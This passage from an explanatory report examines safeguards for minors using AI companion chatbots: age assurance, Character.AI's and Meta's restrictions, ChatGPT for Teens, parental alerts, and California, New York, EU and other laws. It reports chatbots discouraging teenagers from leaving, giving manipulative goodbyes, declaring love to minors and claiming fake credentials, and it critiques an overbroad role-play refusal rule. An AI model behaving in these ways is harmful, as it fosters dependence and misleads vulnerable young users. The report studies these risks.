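The trial should include different kinds of character, since a notice that works for a simulated boyfriend may be useless for a fantasy character such as a dragon. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that children respond to human-like personas with backstories and to fantasy characters whose voice and movements make them seem alive.

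Researchers would measure all four outcomes. They would ask the teenagers which notices they remembered and what they believed about the character, and check whether they followed its advice on something harmless. For attachment and dependence, they would record how upset the teenagers were when they couldn't use the app, whether they could skip a few days, and how much they slept and saw their friends. They would also need to know whether anyone had moved to another app to avoid the notices, because time on the first app would then fall without any benefit to the user.

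The app could also randomise the timing of reminders to test whether interrupting an emotional conversation causes distress. When a reminder was due during such a conversation, the app would either show it at once or wait until the subject had changed, and then ask the teenager how they felt. Comparing hundreds of these responses would show whether immediate reminders caused more distress than delayed ones. If a teenager seemed to be in danger, the app would withhold routine reminders and alert a trained person.

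The trial would need roughly 700 teenagers for each version, or 3,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size that the political experiment could rule out. It would need more to allow for dropouts. It would also need enough lonely teenagers to analyse them separately, in case reminders help sociable teenagers and hurt isolated ones.

Even 3,500 teenagers would be too few to study suicide attempts or other rare emergencies. If one user in 1,000 had such an emergency in three months, each version would probably have one case or none. Operators with millions of users could introduce a new reminder for randomly chosen accounts first and let independent researchers compare the number of emergencies before everyone else received it.

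## What protections have companies tried beyond labels?

Companies have also changed who can talk to AI characters, what the characters can write, how long a chat can last and whether parents are told about it. Most of these measures arrived in 2025 and 2026, after families sued over teenagers' deaths.

| Measure | Harm it targets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Minors using a product meant for adults | Children pass as adults, and adults get the children's version |
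| Separate model or settings for minors | Sexual, violent or frightening replies | Children who pass as adults never get them |
| Ban on romantic role-play | Grooming, and attachment to a "partner" | Flattery gets through, and harmless fiction may not |
| Crisis detection and referral | A suicidal user who gets no help | Software misses hints spread over a long chat |
| Parental controls and alerts | Danger that nobody at home knows about | No parent has linked an account, or the parent reacts badly |
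| Time limits | Lost sleep and neglected friends | The user dismisses the prompt or opens another app |
| Limits on memory | A shared past that makes a character hard to give up | The user pastes the history back in |
| Removal of characters with false credentials | Bad advice that seems to come from a professional | The claim is in the conversation, not in the character's name |

An operator can treat children differently only if it knows which users are children, so most of the other measures depend on age assurance.

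### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI first tried keeping teenagers on its platform and filtering what they saw. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for them that would be more cautious about romance and sex. Common Sense Media later found that the limits on teen accounts could stop working when its testers spoke instead of typing.

On 29 October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that by 25 November users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chats, in which they can write anything to a character (Nolan, 2025). Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reported that teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, with the limit falling every week or so until the cut-off. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users.

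In its explanation, the company acknowledged concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A perfect filter would stop Corvin from writing anything sexual, but a girl could still give up her friends for a Corvin who is always polite.

Teenagers kept the parts of the app that don't involve open-ended conversation. They could make videos with characters and use Stories, in which the user picks characters and a premise and then chooses what happens next. According to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, they could also generate images and reread their old chats.

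To identify minors, Character.AI combined its own age model with tools from Persona, an identity-verification company. One signal was the type of character a user chose to talk to. This seems error-prone, since many adults also like cartoon heroes, and PiunikaWeb describes a later change that used Google logins to reduce the number of adults misclassified as minors. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) explains that users whose age remained in doubt might have to submit to facial recognition or show government ID.

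No independent test appears to have measured how many minors still chat with the characters. The state attorneys general in the company's bankruptcy case say that the restriction applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get round it, and that it doesn't cover Stories. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises their court notice, also reports their warning that the restriction is voluntary and that a buyer could drop it. The states have been investigating the company, so they are not neutral, but every age limit does depend on correctly identifying who is a minor.

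The sale of Character.ai has tested how well voluntary promises last. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the company's draft contract left out all nine conditions the states had set. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had offered over $32 million, as the winning bidder for the platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company describes the buyer as committed to the existing safety standards and says the transfer excludes under-18 accounts and their data. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

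If the court approves those terms, teenagers will presumably lose their Stories and old chats too. If a 14-year-old signed up with an adult's birthdate and the age model didn't flag her account, the exclusion will miss her, as the ban does, and her chats will go to the buyer with the adults' chats.

### How age assurance works, and how often it fails

The simplest age assurance method is to ask for a birthdate, but a 12-year-old can make one up. Document checks are much harder to fool, though a child may borrow a brother's licence. Methods that estimate age from a face or behaviour fall between these two. ChatGPT's age model uses the account's age, the times of day the user is active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

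This kind of estimate is a probability, and the operator decides how high it must be before the software treats a user as a child. Suppose a service has a million users and 10% are minors, which is close to the share of Character.AI's American accounts with a declared age under 18. The table shows three possible settings, with invented error rates.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Children who pass as adults | Adults treated as children |
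|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 2% | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| Middle | 15% | 5% | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Strict | 5% | 15% | 5,000 | 135,000 |

In the middle row, the service would miss 15% of 100,000 minors, or 15,000, and misclassify 5% of 900,000 adults, or 45,000. It would put 130,000 people in its under-18 version, about a third of them adults. With the strict setting, adults would outnumber minors there. Changing the setting reduces one type of error but increases the other.

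Overall rates like these also don't show which children the software misses. A 17-year-old writes much like a 19-year-old, so many of the errors will involve people near the age limit, where they probably matter least. But the software can also miss a 12-year-old with a new account and a false birthdate.

OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that ChatGPT will automatically move users into its teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger this switch from accounts registered to adults. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts with hints that the user was young, such as mentions of locker combinations, middle-school homework and starting puberty, and eventually wrote outright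 that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

This isn't an error rate for real children, because a week-old test account gives the model little history, and the testers may have kept adult hours. Still, a system that ignores a user's repeated statement that she is 13 is missing an obvious clue. OpenAI may have reason to distrust such statements, since an adult can type the same words in a story, but asking for confirmation would take little effort.

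### The privacy cost of fewer errors

To reduce both errors at once, an operator needs to know more about its users. OpenAI lets adults it has wrongly flagged as minors restore full access by submitting a selfie, which Persona checks. In the middle row of the example, if 80% of the flagged adults did this, 36,000 people would submit selfies and 9,000 would remain in the children's version. The 15,000 children who passed as adults would be unaffected, because the operator would have no reason to ask them for proof of age.

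To find those children, the service would have to check everyone. Even if the check never failed, another 855,000 adults would have to show their face or an identity document, or 57 adults for each child found.

How much this matters depends on who keeps the data. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Even that is more than OpenAI needs, which is only whether the user is over 18. Character.AI has made a similar promise about IDs. Deletion limits the damage from a breach but doesn't rule one out. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

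Estimating age from behaviour spares most people an ID check, but the company has to analyse when they are awake and how they use the service. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that smaller AI firms might be tempted to use age-check data to target advertising. If a company goes bankrupt, the data it collected can also be treated as an asset, including risk scores it may have created to protect distressed users. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the records Character.AI originally proposed to sell included location-related metadata and internal risk scores for users it had flagged.

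### Meta's suspension of AI characters for teenagers

Meta also began with filters and then moved towards cutting off teenagers' access to characters. In August 2025, after Reuters published Meta's internal standards, the company said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers, and would limit which characters they could reach. In October it promised controls that would let parents block particular characters or turn off private chats with all of them.

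In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on all its apps until a new version with parental controls was ready. The suspension applied to accounts with a teenager's birthdate and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. Like any age estimate, it can miss some teenagers and block some adults. In August 2026 Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that Meta had agreed to sweeping changes in how minors can use Instagram and Facebook in general.

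The suspension left teenagers with access to Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot. A lonely boy who has lost access to his AI character can still confide in Meta AI in the same app. The suspension also can't stop an outsider from connecting a chatbot to an ordinary account and calling it "Jess, 16".

### What changed in ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept its teenage users but changed the product for them. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and interface features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. According to rules quoted by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the model should not suggest that it has feelings for a young user, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when the role-play is not graphic.

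The ban on sexual role-play worked in the Institute's tests. The ban on violent role-play is harder to defend, because it seems to cover a lot of ordinary adventure fiction. A 15-year-old who types "I draw my sword and run at the dragon" is playing a violent scene in the first person. She could presumably ask for a story about a knight instead, but then she would be reading the scene rather than taking part in it.

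The rules against acting like a friend had less effect. In the Institute's test conversations about friendship, Fowler found the replies no better after the launch than before. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Warmth that discourages a teenager from leaving is harder to forbid precisely than a phrase like "I love you" because it can take many forms.

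Crisis-detection software scores messages for signs of danger and triggers a referral or a safer reply when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the software interrupts harmless fiction, such as a murder mystery, with a hotline number, and if it is too high, the software misses a child in danger. After the launch, ChatGPT more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But on prompts where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was necessary, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific kind of health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

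Those figures don't prove that teen mode caused the decline. The Institute ran the same prompts a few weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. Some replies may also have suggested "talk to an adult you trust" instead of the hotline, which is reasonable advice but nearly useless to a teenager who has no such adult.

Character.AI has made similar changes for adults. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2026 the company announced closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who express suicidal thoughts.

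### Time, memory and false credentials

ChatGPT for Teens suggests a break after 90 minutes of activity within three hours, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The article also describes a stronger measure called Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. Quiet Hours could protect the sleep of a boy who chats until 2 a.m., unless he has another chatbot on his phone. The break prompt wouldn't appear for a girl who talks to a character for 40 minutes each night and can't sleep without it. A strict limit could also end a conversation just after someone has mentioned wanting to die, so a sensible limit would make an exception and connect the user to a person.

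Limiting memory targets attachment more directly, because a character that forgets last week's argument can't build a shared past from it. Parents can turn off ChatGPT's memory and chat history. Determined users might respond like the teenagers on Reddit who kept biographies of their characters and copied old chats into new accounts. Limiting memory can also make a chatbot less safe, because one that remembers a user skipping lunch on Monday is better placed to recognise that a question about avoiding dinner on Friday may be a warning sign. No one appears to have tested whether turning memory off reduces dependence, and a user who is already attached might feel they had lost the character.

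Removing characters that claim to be doctors or therapists ought to be the easiest of these measures, since there is little reason to allow fake credentials. The attorneys general want any buyer of Character.AI to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or lawyers. Searching names and descriptions for words like "psychologist" will find the obvious ones, but a search for "Dr" will also flag fictional doctors such as Dr Watson, and both will miss a character called "Calm Corvin" whom the model describes as a qualified counsellor when someone asks. It would be better to ask each character for medical advice and about its training, and see whether it invents any. Fictional doctors could then stay, as long as they didn't prescribe anything to the user.

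### Should a chatbot alert parents?

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenager's and can alert them when its software detects signs that the teenager may hurt themselves. According to Brinsa, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert, which doesn't include the conversation.

The alerts are unreliable on present evidence. In the Institute's tests, new accounts triggered none, even after an hour of talk about self-harm. Fowler counts four alerts across all the testing, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations behind it. OpenAI later disclosed that the system can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This might explain some of the failures, but Fowler describes others well after that period. The figure in the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*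 (2026) overstates the problem somewhat, because a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message in a conversation.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm ran the smaller test with four linked accounts, and all three alerts concerned suicide or self-harm. None concerned eating disorders, although the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful. The Irish parent also learned that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. A pause stops further dangerous advice, but it also leaves distressed children without the chatbot they had been confiding in, when they most need someone with them.

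If the alerts worked, the case for them would be strong. A parent who quickly learns that their child is thinking of suicide can sit with them, lock away medicines and call a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. A teenager may also be relieved that someone else has told their parents.

But many teenagers confide in chatbots because no real person is listening. Some who know about parental alerts will say less or move to an app without them, and their parents will then hear nothing. Nobody has measured how many would do this. If enough did, the alerts could do more harm than good, even if they identified some children in danger.

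Some parents are also a danger to their children. A gay 15-year-old may be in despair because of what his father would do if he found out. The alert wouldn't include the conversation, but it would give the father a reason to take the phone and read it. If a girl harms herself because someone at home is abusing her, the warning may go to the abuser. Parents who link accounts are also probably more attentive than most, so teenagers with nobody to help them at home are less likely to have alerts.

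These objections are reasons to keep alerts narrow. An operator would send one only when a life seems to be at risk, and never because a teenager is sad, angry or curious about sex. Teenagers should know beforehand what triggers an alert, and be able to choose another adult, such as an aunt or school counsellor, to receive it instead of a parent.

### Cutting minors off or keeping a restricted version

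Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised Character.AI's decision to cut minors off, although others doubted its age checks. The company itself made the best argument for a cut-off, which is that a relationship with a chatbot can harm a young user even when every message is acceptable. A restricted product also has to work in millions of conversations, and the tests of ChatGPT for Teens found failures in several of its most important protections.

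The main practical objection to cutting off teenagers' access is that they may switch to something less safe. A teenager who loses access to Character.AI can install PolyBuzz, which did worst in the audit of manipulative goodbyes, or open a new account as an adult and get the version with fewer protections. Either could leave her worse off than a supervised teen version would. But some teenagers will stop, especially those who used the app out of boredom. No published study appears to show how many of the roughly two million affected users did each of these things.

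The Institute recommends that OpenAI make ChatGPT adults-only until its protections work, but this would rely on the same age checks that failed in the Institute's own test. It would also take a homework tool away from 16-year-olds who are honest about their age, but not from those who lie. Fixing the teen version seems better for a general-purpose chatbot that most American teenagers already use. The case for an age cut-off is stronger for a service whose product is a relationship with a character who acts as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

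Even a justified cut-off can hurt attached users, who may grieve for the character. Character.AI gave users four weeks' notice, gradually lowered their daily limits and let them keep access to old chats, which was far better than Replika's overnight change in 2023. A longer notice period might have helped the most dependent users, but it would have left everyone else exposed for longer.

A ban on all open-ended chat also removes a lot of harmless fiction, some of which Stories preserves. A teenager can still send a knight on an adventure, but she can't come back later to talk to a character about her exam. The attorneys general treat Stories as a gap in the restriction, and it could become one if the company let users type freely or let characters remember them from one story to the next. Without those features, Stories is a reasonable way to offer a 15-year-old interactive fiction but not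 a companion.

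## What does the law require of companion chatbots?

The first American laws on companion chatbots, which New York and California passed in 2025, mainly require operators to tell users that a character isn't human and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. The laws those states added in 2026 also regulate the product itself, including what a character may write to a minor, what it may remember and, in California, how long a child can chat. Most of the newer duties begin in 2027, so teenagers using companion apps in December 2026 had little more than the older protections.

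### Reminders and crisis referrals

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and protects users of all ages. It covers AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users, in writing or aloud, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of each interaction, or just once a day if there are several, and at least every three hours if an interaction continues.

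Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At a minimum, the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that only New York's attorney general can seek penalties.

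California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". That could include ChatGPT, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the operator markets it. The law exempts customer-service bots, smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship, and video-game characters that can discuss only the game.

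California law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell adults that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. No published trial appears to show that such reminders reduce dependence. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct, but neither rule prohibits a written romance. A 13-year-old who has given a false birthdate gets none of the extra protection unless the operator finds out that they are a minor.

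SB 243 also bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and they must publish that protocol. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the software failed to detect them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

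Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. Newsday (2025) reported that it would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom thought this might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since nobody can guarantee what a language model will write across millions of conversations. The law he signed a year later mostly requires "reasonable measures" instead.

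### What Adam's Law adds in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the law is named after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, and it passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. CalMatters (2026) publishes the enacted text.

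An operator must first work out which users are under 18. It will normally rely on an age signal, which a separate California law requires devices and app stores to send to apps. Whoever sets up the phone enters a birthdate or age, and the app receives an age bracket, so a child who inherits her father's phone may appear to be an adult. Free Speech Coalition's *California's Device-Based Age-Verification Bill Does Not Apply to Adult Sites* notes that the signal goes to apps but not websites, so an operator would need another method for a child who opens the chatbot in a browser. For that, Adam's Law refers the operator to the age rules in California's law on addictive social media feeds. Alternatively, the operator can give everyone the children's protections and avoid sorting users by age.

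Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to them, as well as serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only publicly available benchmarks, it must justify not doing other tests. This is sensible because a standard set of single questions can miss failures that testers have found late in long conversations.

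The law also sets four default limits for children:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
- Time with all of the operator's companion chatbots adds up to at most two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, which stay in place if no parent has linked an account. The limits target constant availability and a shared past, which seem to help attachment grow. For users aged 16 and 17, operators can turn memory on by default if they have effective controls that stop it from weakening other safeguards. Users of this age can also reopen saved chats, provided the operator doesn't use those chats to build a lasting profile. There is no such exception for younger children, so a 15-year-old's long-running role-play adventure may have to restart each time.

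Information needed to keep a child safe doesn't count as memory under the law, so a chatbot could still connect warning signs from different days. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child could spend two hours on one company's app and then open another's.

When there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, the enacted text requires the operator to notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. This is looser than the authors' press release, which describes a requirement to notify a parent. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves in connection with the chats. It must then also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

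An operator that chooses to alert a parent about an imminent threat must tell the child, and must not send the alert if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. This gives some protection to a teenager with a violent father, but only if the operator can tell from the conversation that he is violent.

Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of output that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, producing sexual material and discouraging a child from talking to an appropriate adult. Others are aimed at the relationship itself. The character shouldn't:

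- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express or simulate romantic interest in the child
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage reliance on it for emotional support
- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often
- use praise out of proportion to the context
- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encourage the child to hide their use or get round parental controls.

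Under these rules, an operator would struggle to defend a companion chatbot that answers a user's goodbye with a manipulative reply such as "You're leaving already?" But a single bad reply doesn't automatically break the law, because the operator's duty is to take reasonable measures. A court would have to consider what the operator had done to prevent such replies.

Independent auditors will check the larger operators every two years. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the operator can't make payment depend on them. The public will see only a high-level summary, while the attorney general will receive a more detailed one and can request the full report for cause. Until 2032 the audit rules exempt any operator whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous year. Judging by the winning bid for its platform, Character.AI is probably exempt, unless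 its buyer earns far more. OpenAI and Meta will therefore have to pay for audits that many specialist companion apps won't need.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the operator broke the rules on crises, default limits, notices or outputs. This right to sue doesn't cover a missing risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, and families don't get the $1,000 minimum award that SB 243 provides.

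### A gap of six months

Adam's Law starts in stages:

| Date | What changes in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operators must determine users' ages; SB 243's extra duties towards known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, crisis rules, child-friendly notices, output rules, and limits on advertising and data use begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for operators to test safety controls with children and parents, and for the attorney general to open a complaints system |
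| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for larger operators' first audits |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

The first two dates appear to leave a six-month gap in the rules. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) explains that most California laws take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them unless they set another date. Adam's Law sets no later date for removing SB 243's three-hour reminders to minors and its limits on sexual material, so these would end on 1 January, but their replacements don't start until 1 July.

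This looks like a drafting mistake. Operators will still have to maintain crisis protocols and give notices to users who would otherwise be misled, and few are likely to remove a safeguard for half a year. But if a child were harmed in that period, the duty the family wanted to rely on might not exist.

From July, the law will also ban the sale of personal information that operators collect from children through companion chatbots, but the ban will come too late to apply to the sale of Character.AI.

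### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's newer law, S9051B/A10379C, prohibits certain features instead of requiring audits and risk assessments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. A tool for customer service, research or technical help is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics.

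The table paraphrases the twelve features in the text from the New York State Senate. The examples are invented, and some are debatable.

| Unsafe feature | What it might cover |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was scared when you didn't write" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your therapist, I'd wait" |
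| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when asked | "I liked the second book best" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "Nobody writes as well as you" |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you feeling lonely tonight?" |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before | "How did the resit go?" |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | A profile that presents the character as a living girl |
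| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation | Nothing until there is a regulation |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Advice on hiding skipped meals |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Don't tell your mum about us" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Continuing a gripping role-play through a crisis |
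| Sexually explicit material | An explicit role-play |

An operator can offer these features only to users it has determined to be adults, using an age check the law accepts. Everyone else gets the restricted version, so adults in New York will have to prove their age to use the features. An operator can take a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

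The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't create a right for families to sue.

The main criticism is that some of the categories are unclear. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Gluck told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that the categories are broadly worded and somewhat undefined. For example, "I think you should tell your mother" is good advice to a bullied child but is also framed as a personal opinion.

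In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State also objected that the law's definition was too broad, covering homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final version has exemptions for specialised tools, but a maths tutor that can also chat about a pupil's weekend would probably still be covered.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Its broad wording has some merit, since a chatbot could easily get round a ban on "I love you" by saying "you're the best part of my day". But operators that face $25,000 penalties may make their chatbots very bland out of caution. The attorney general can reduce that risk by issuing rules with examples of acceptable replies.

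More seriously, the restriction on memory, unlike California's, has no exception for safety. If a boy writes on Tuesday that he wants to die and comes back on Wednesday to ask about his father's medicine cabinet, the restriction bars the chatbot from using the first message to interpret the second. The crisis protocol in the 2025 law still applies and may give operators an argument for using the earlier message, but they shouldn't have to rely on a lawyer's interpretation to protect him.

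### The European Union's notice and Italy's fine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. A provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the obligations cover AI companions and social media bots. Users must be told that they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, and children must be able to understand the notice if they may use the system. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a hidden watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". The guidelines recommend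 permanent labels where the risks justify them, but warn that people stop noticing banners.

An app called "AI Girlfriend" could fairly claim the exception for obvious cases, but "Jess, 16" could not. The company or person who built and launched Jess would have to give the notice, but a platform that only carries her messages would not. The guidelines also exclude messages that an AI drafts but a person properly reviews and sends. A fan who writes to Maya, the invented influencer, may therefore never learn that a language model wrote her affectionate replies, as long as a human assistant reviewed each one before sending it.

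Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content (European Commission, 2026). Chatbot notices got no such extension. Companies that violate Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't restrict what a character says once the user knows it is an AI. Article 5 might, because it bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses due to their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion that threatened to kill itself whenever a child logged off could fall under that ban. But a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely. This would be difficult for milder pleas to stay, because little is known about their long-term effects on children.

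European regulators had already used data protection law against a companion app. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for having no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks, although Luka said minors couldn't use the service. Luka could have fixed both problems without changing what Replika said to adults.

### A four-hour chat with a character that says "I love you"

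Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to Corvin, a chatbot character, from eight in the evening until midnight. The chatbot has saved from earlier chats that she failed her maths exam, and at ten Corvin tells her he loves her. Assume that the operator knows her age and that the chatbot counts as a companion under each law.

| Law | Notices she gets | "I love you" | Four hours of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
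| California, December 2026 | AI disclosure, then a reminder by 11 p.m. | No rule against it | No limit |
| California, from 1 July 2027 | Child-friendly notice, repeated periodically | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| New York, December 2026 | At 8 p.m. and by 11 p.m. | No rule against it | No limit |
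| New York, from 1 January 2027 | At 8 p.m. and by 11 p.m. | Prohibited | No limit |
| European Union | By the first message, unless it is obvious | Article 50 doesn't cover it; Article 5 might in an extreme case | No limit |

New York's new law will stop a companion chatbot from declaring love to a young user, but the chatbot could still help her with algebra until midnight. California's law will normally require it to stop earlier. That law sets no minimum break between sessions, so she could probably stop after an hour, take a short break and return for a second hour. Her parents could lift the time limits, but they couldn't allow the chatbot to pursue a romance with her.

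The character also mentions her exam, which is legal in both New York and California in December 2026. From January 2027, this would be an unsafe feature in New York if she had told the character about the exam in an earlier session. From July, California's default settings would prevent the character from remembering it.

The results change if the operator doesn't know she is 15. Under SB 243, the operator must give her a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. Under New York's new law, claiming to be 19 doesn't give her access to the romantic Corvin. But if an acceptable age check mistakes her for an adult, the operator probably hasn't violated that law, because it defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. In California, she would be treated as an adult if her phone reported that she was one and nothing else indicated that she was a minor.

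California's rule concerns romantic interest "in the child", so an operator could argue that Corvin expressed love only for the lighthouse apprentice she was playing. That argument is weaker in New York, where the law expressly covers fictional characters.

The penalties are harder to predict. New York's law doesn't specify whether ten declarations of love would count as one violation or ten, which could change the penalty by up to $225,000. In California, her parents could sue only if the breach caused actual harm, and one "I love you" is unlikely to have caused serious emotional distress. A European regulator could fine the operator for leaving out the notice, but probably couldn't fine it for the declaration alone.

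### China, Australia and the United Kingdom

China regulates users' relationships with chatbots most directly. Its rules on human-like interactive AI, in force since July 2026, forbid operators from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. An app there could not offer Corvin to a 15-year-old as a boyfriend, even if it clearly labelled him as an AI. Operators must also remind all users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone appears to be in danger.

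Australia's rules focus on harmful content. Since March 2026, industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, with age checks where the risk is high. The country's online safety regulator can enforce the codes, and penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The codes would cover explicit role-play, but they would not stop a polite, devoted character from keeping a child up until midnight.

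The United Kingdom has no law specifically on companion chatbots. Its Online Safety Act covers services where users can share the characters they make, and requires strong age checks for pornography. A private chat with a company's own chatbot could fall outside the Act if users couldn't share characters and the chatbot didn't produce pornography or search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. The change would not affect Corvin's declaration of love, because it is not illegal.

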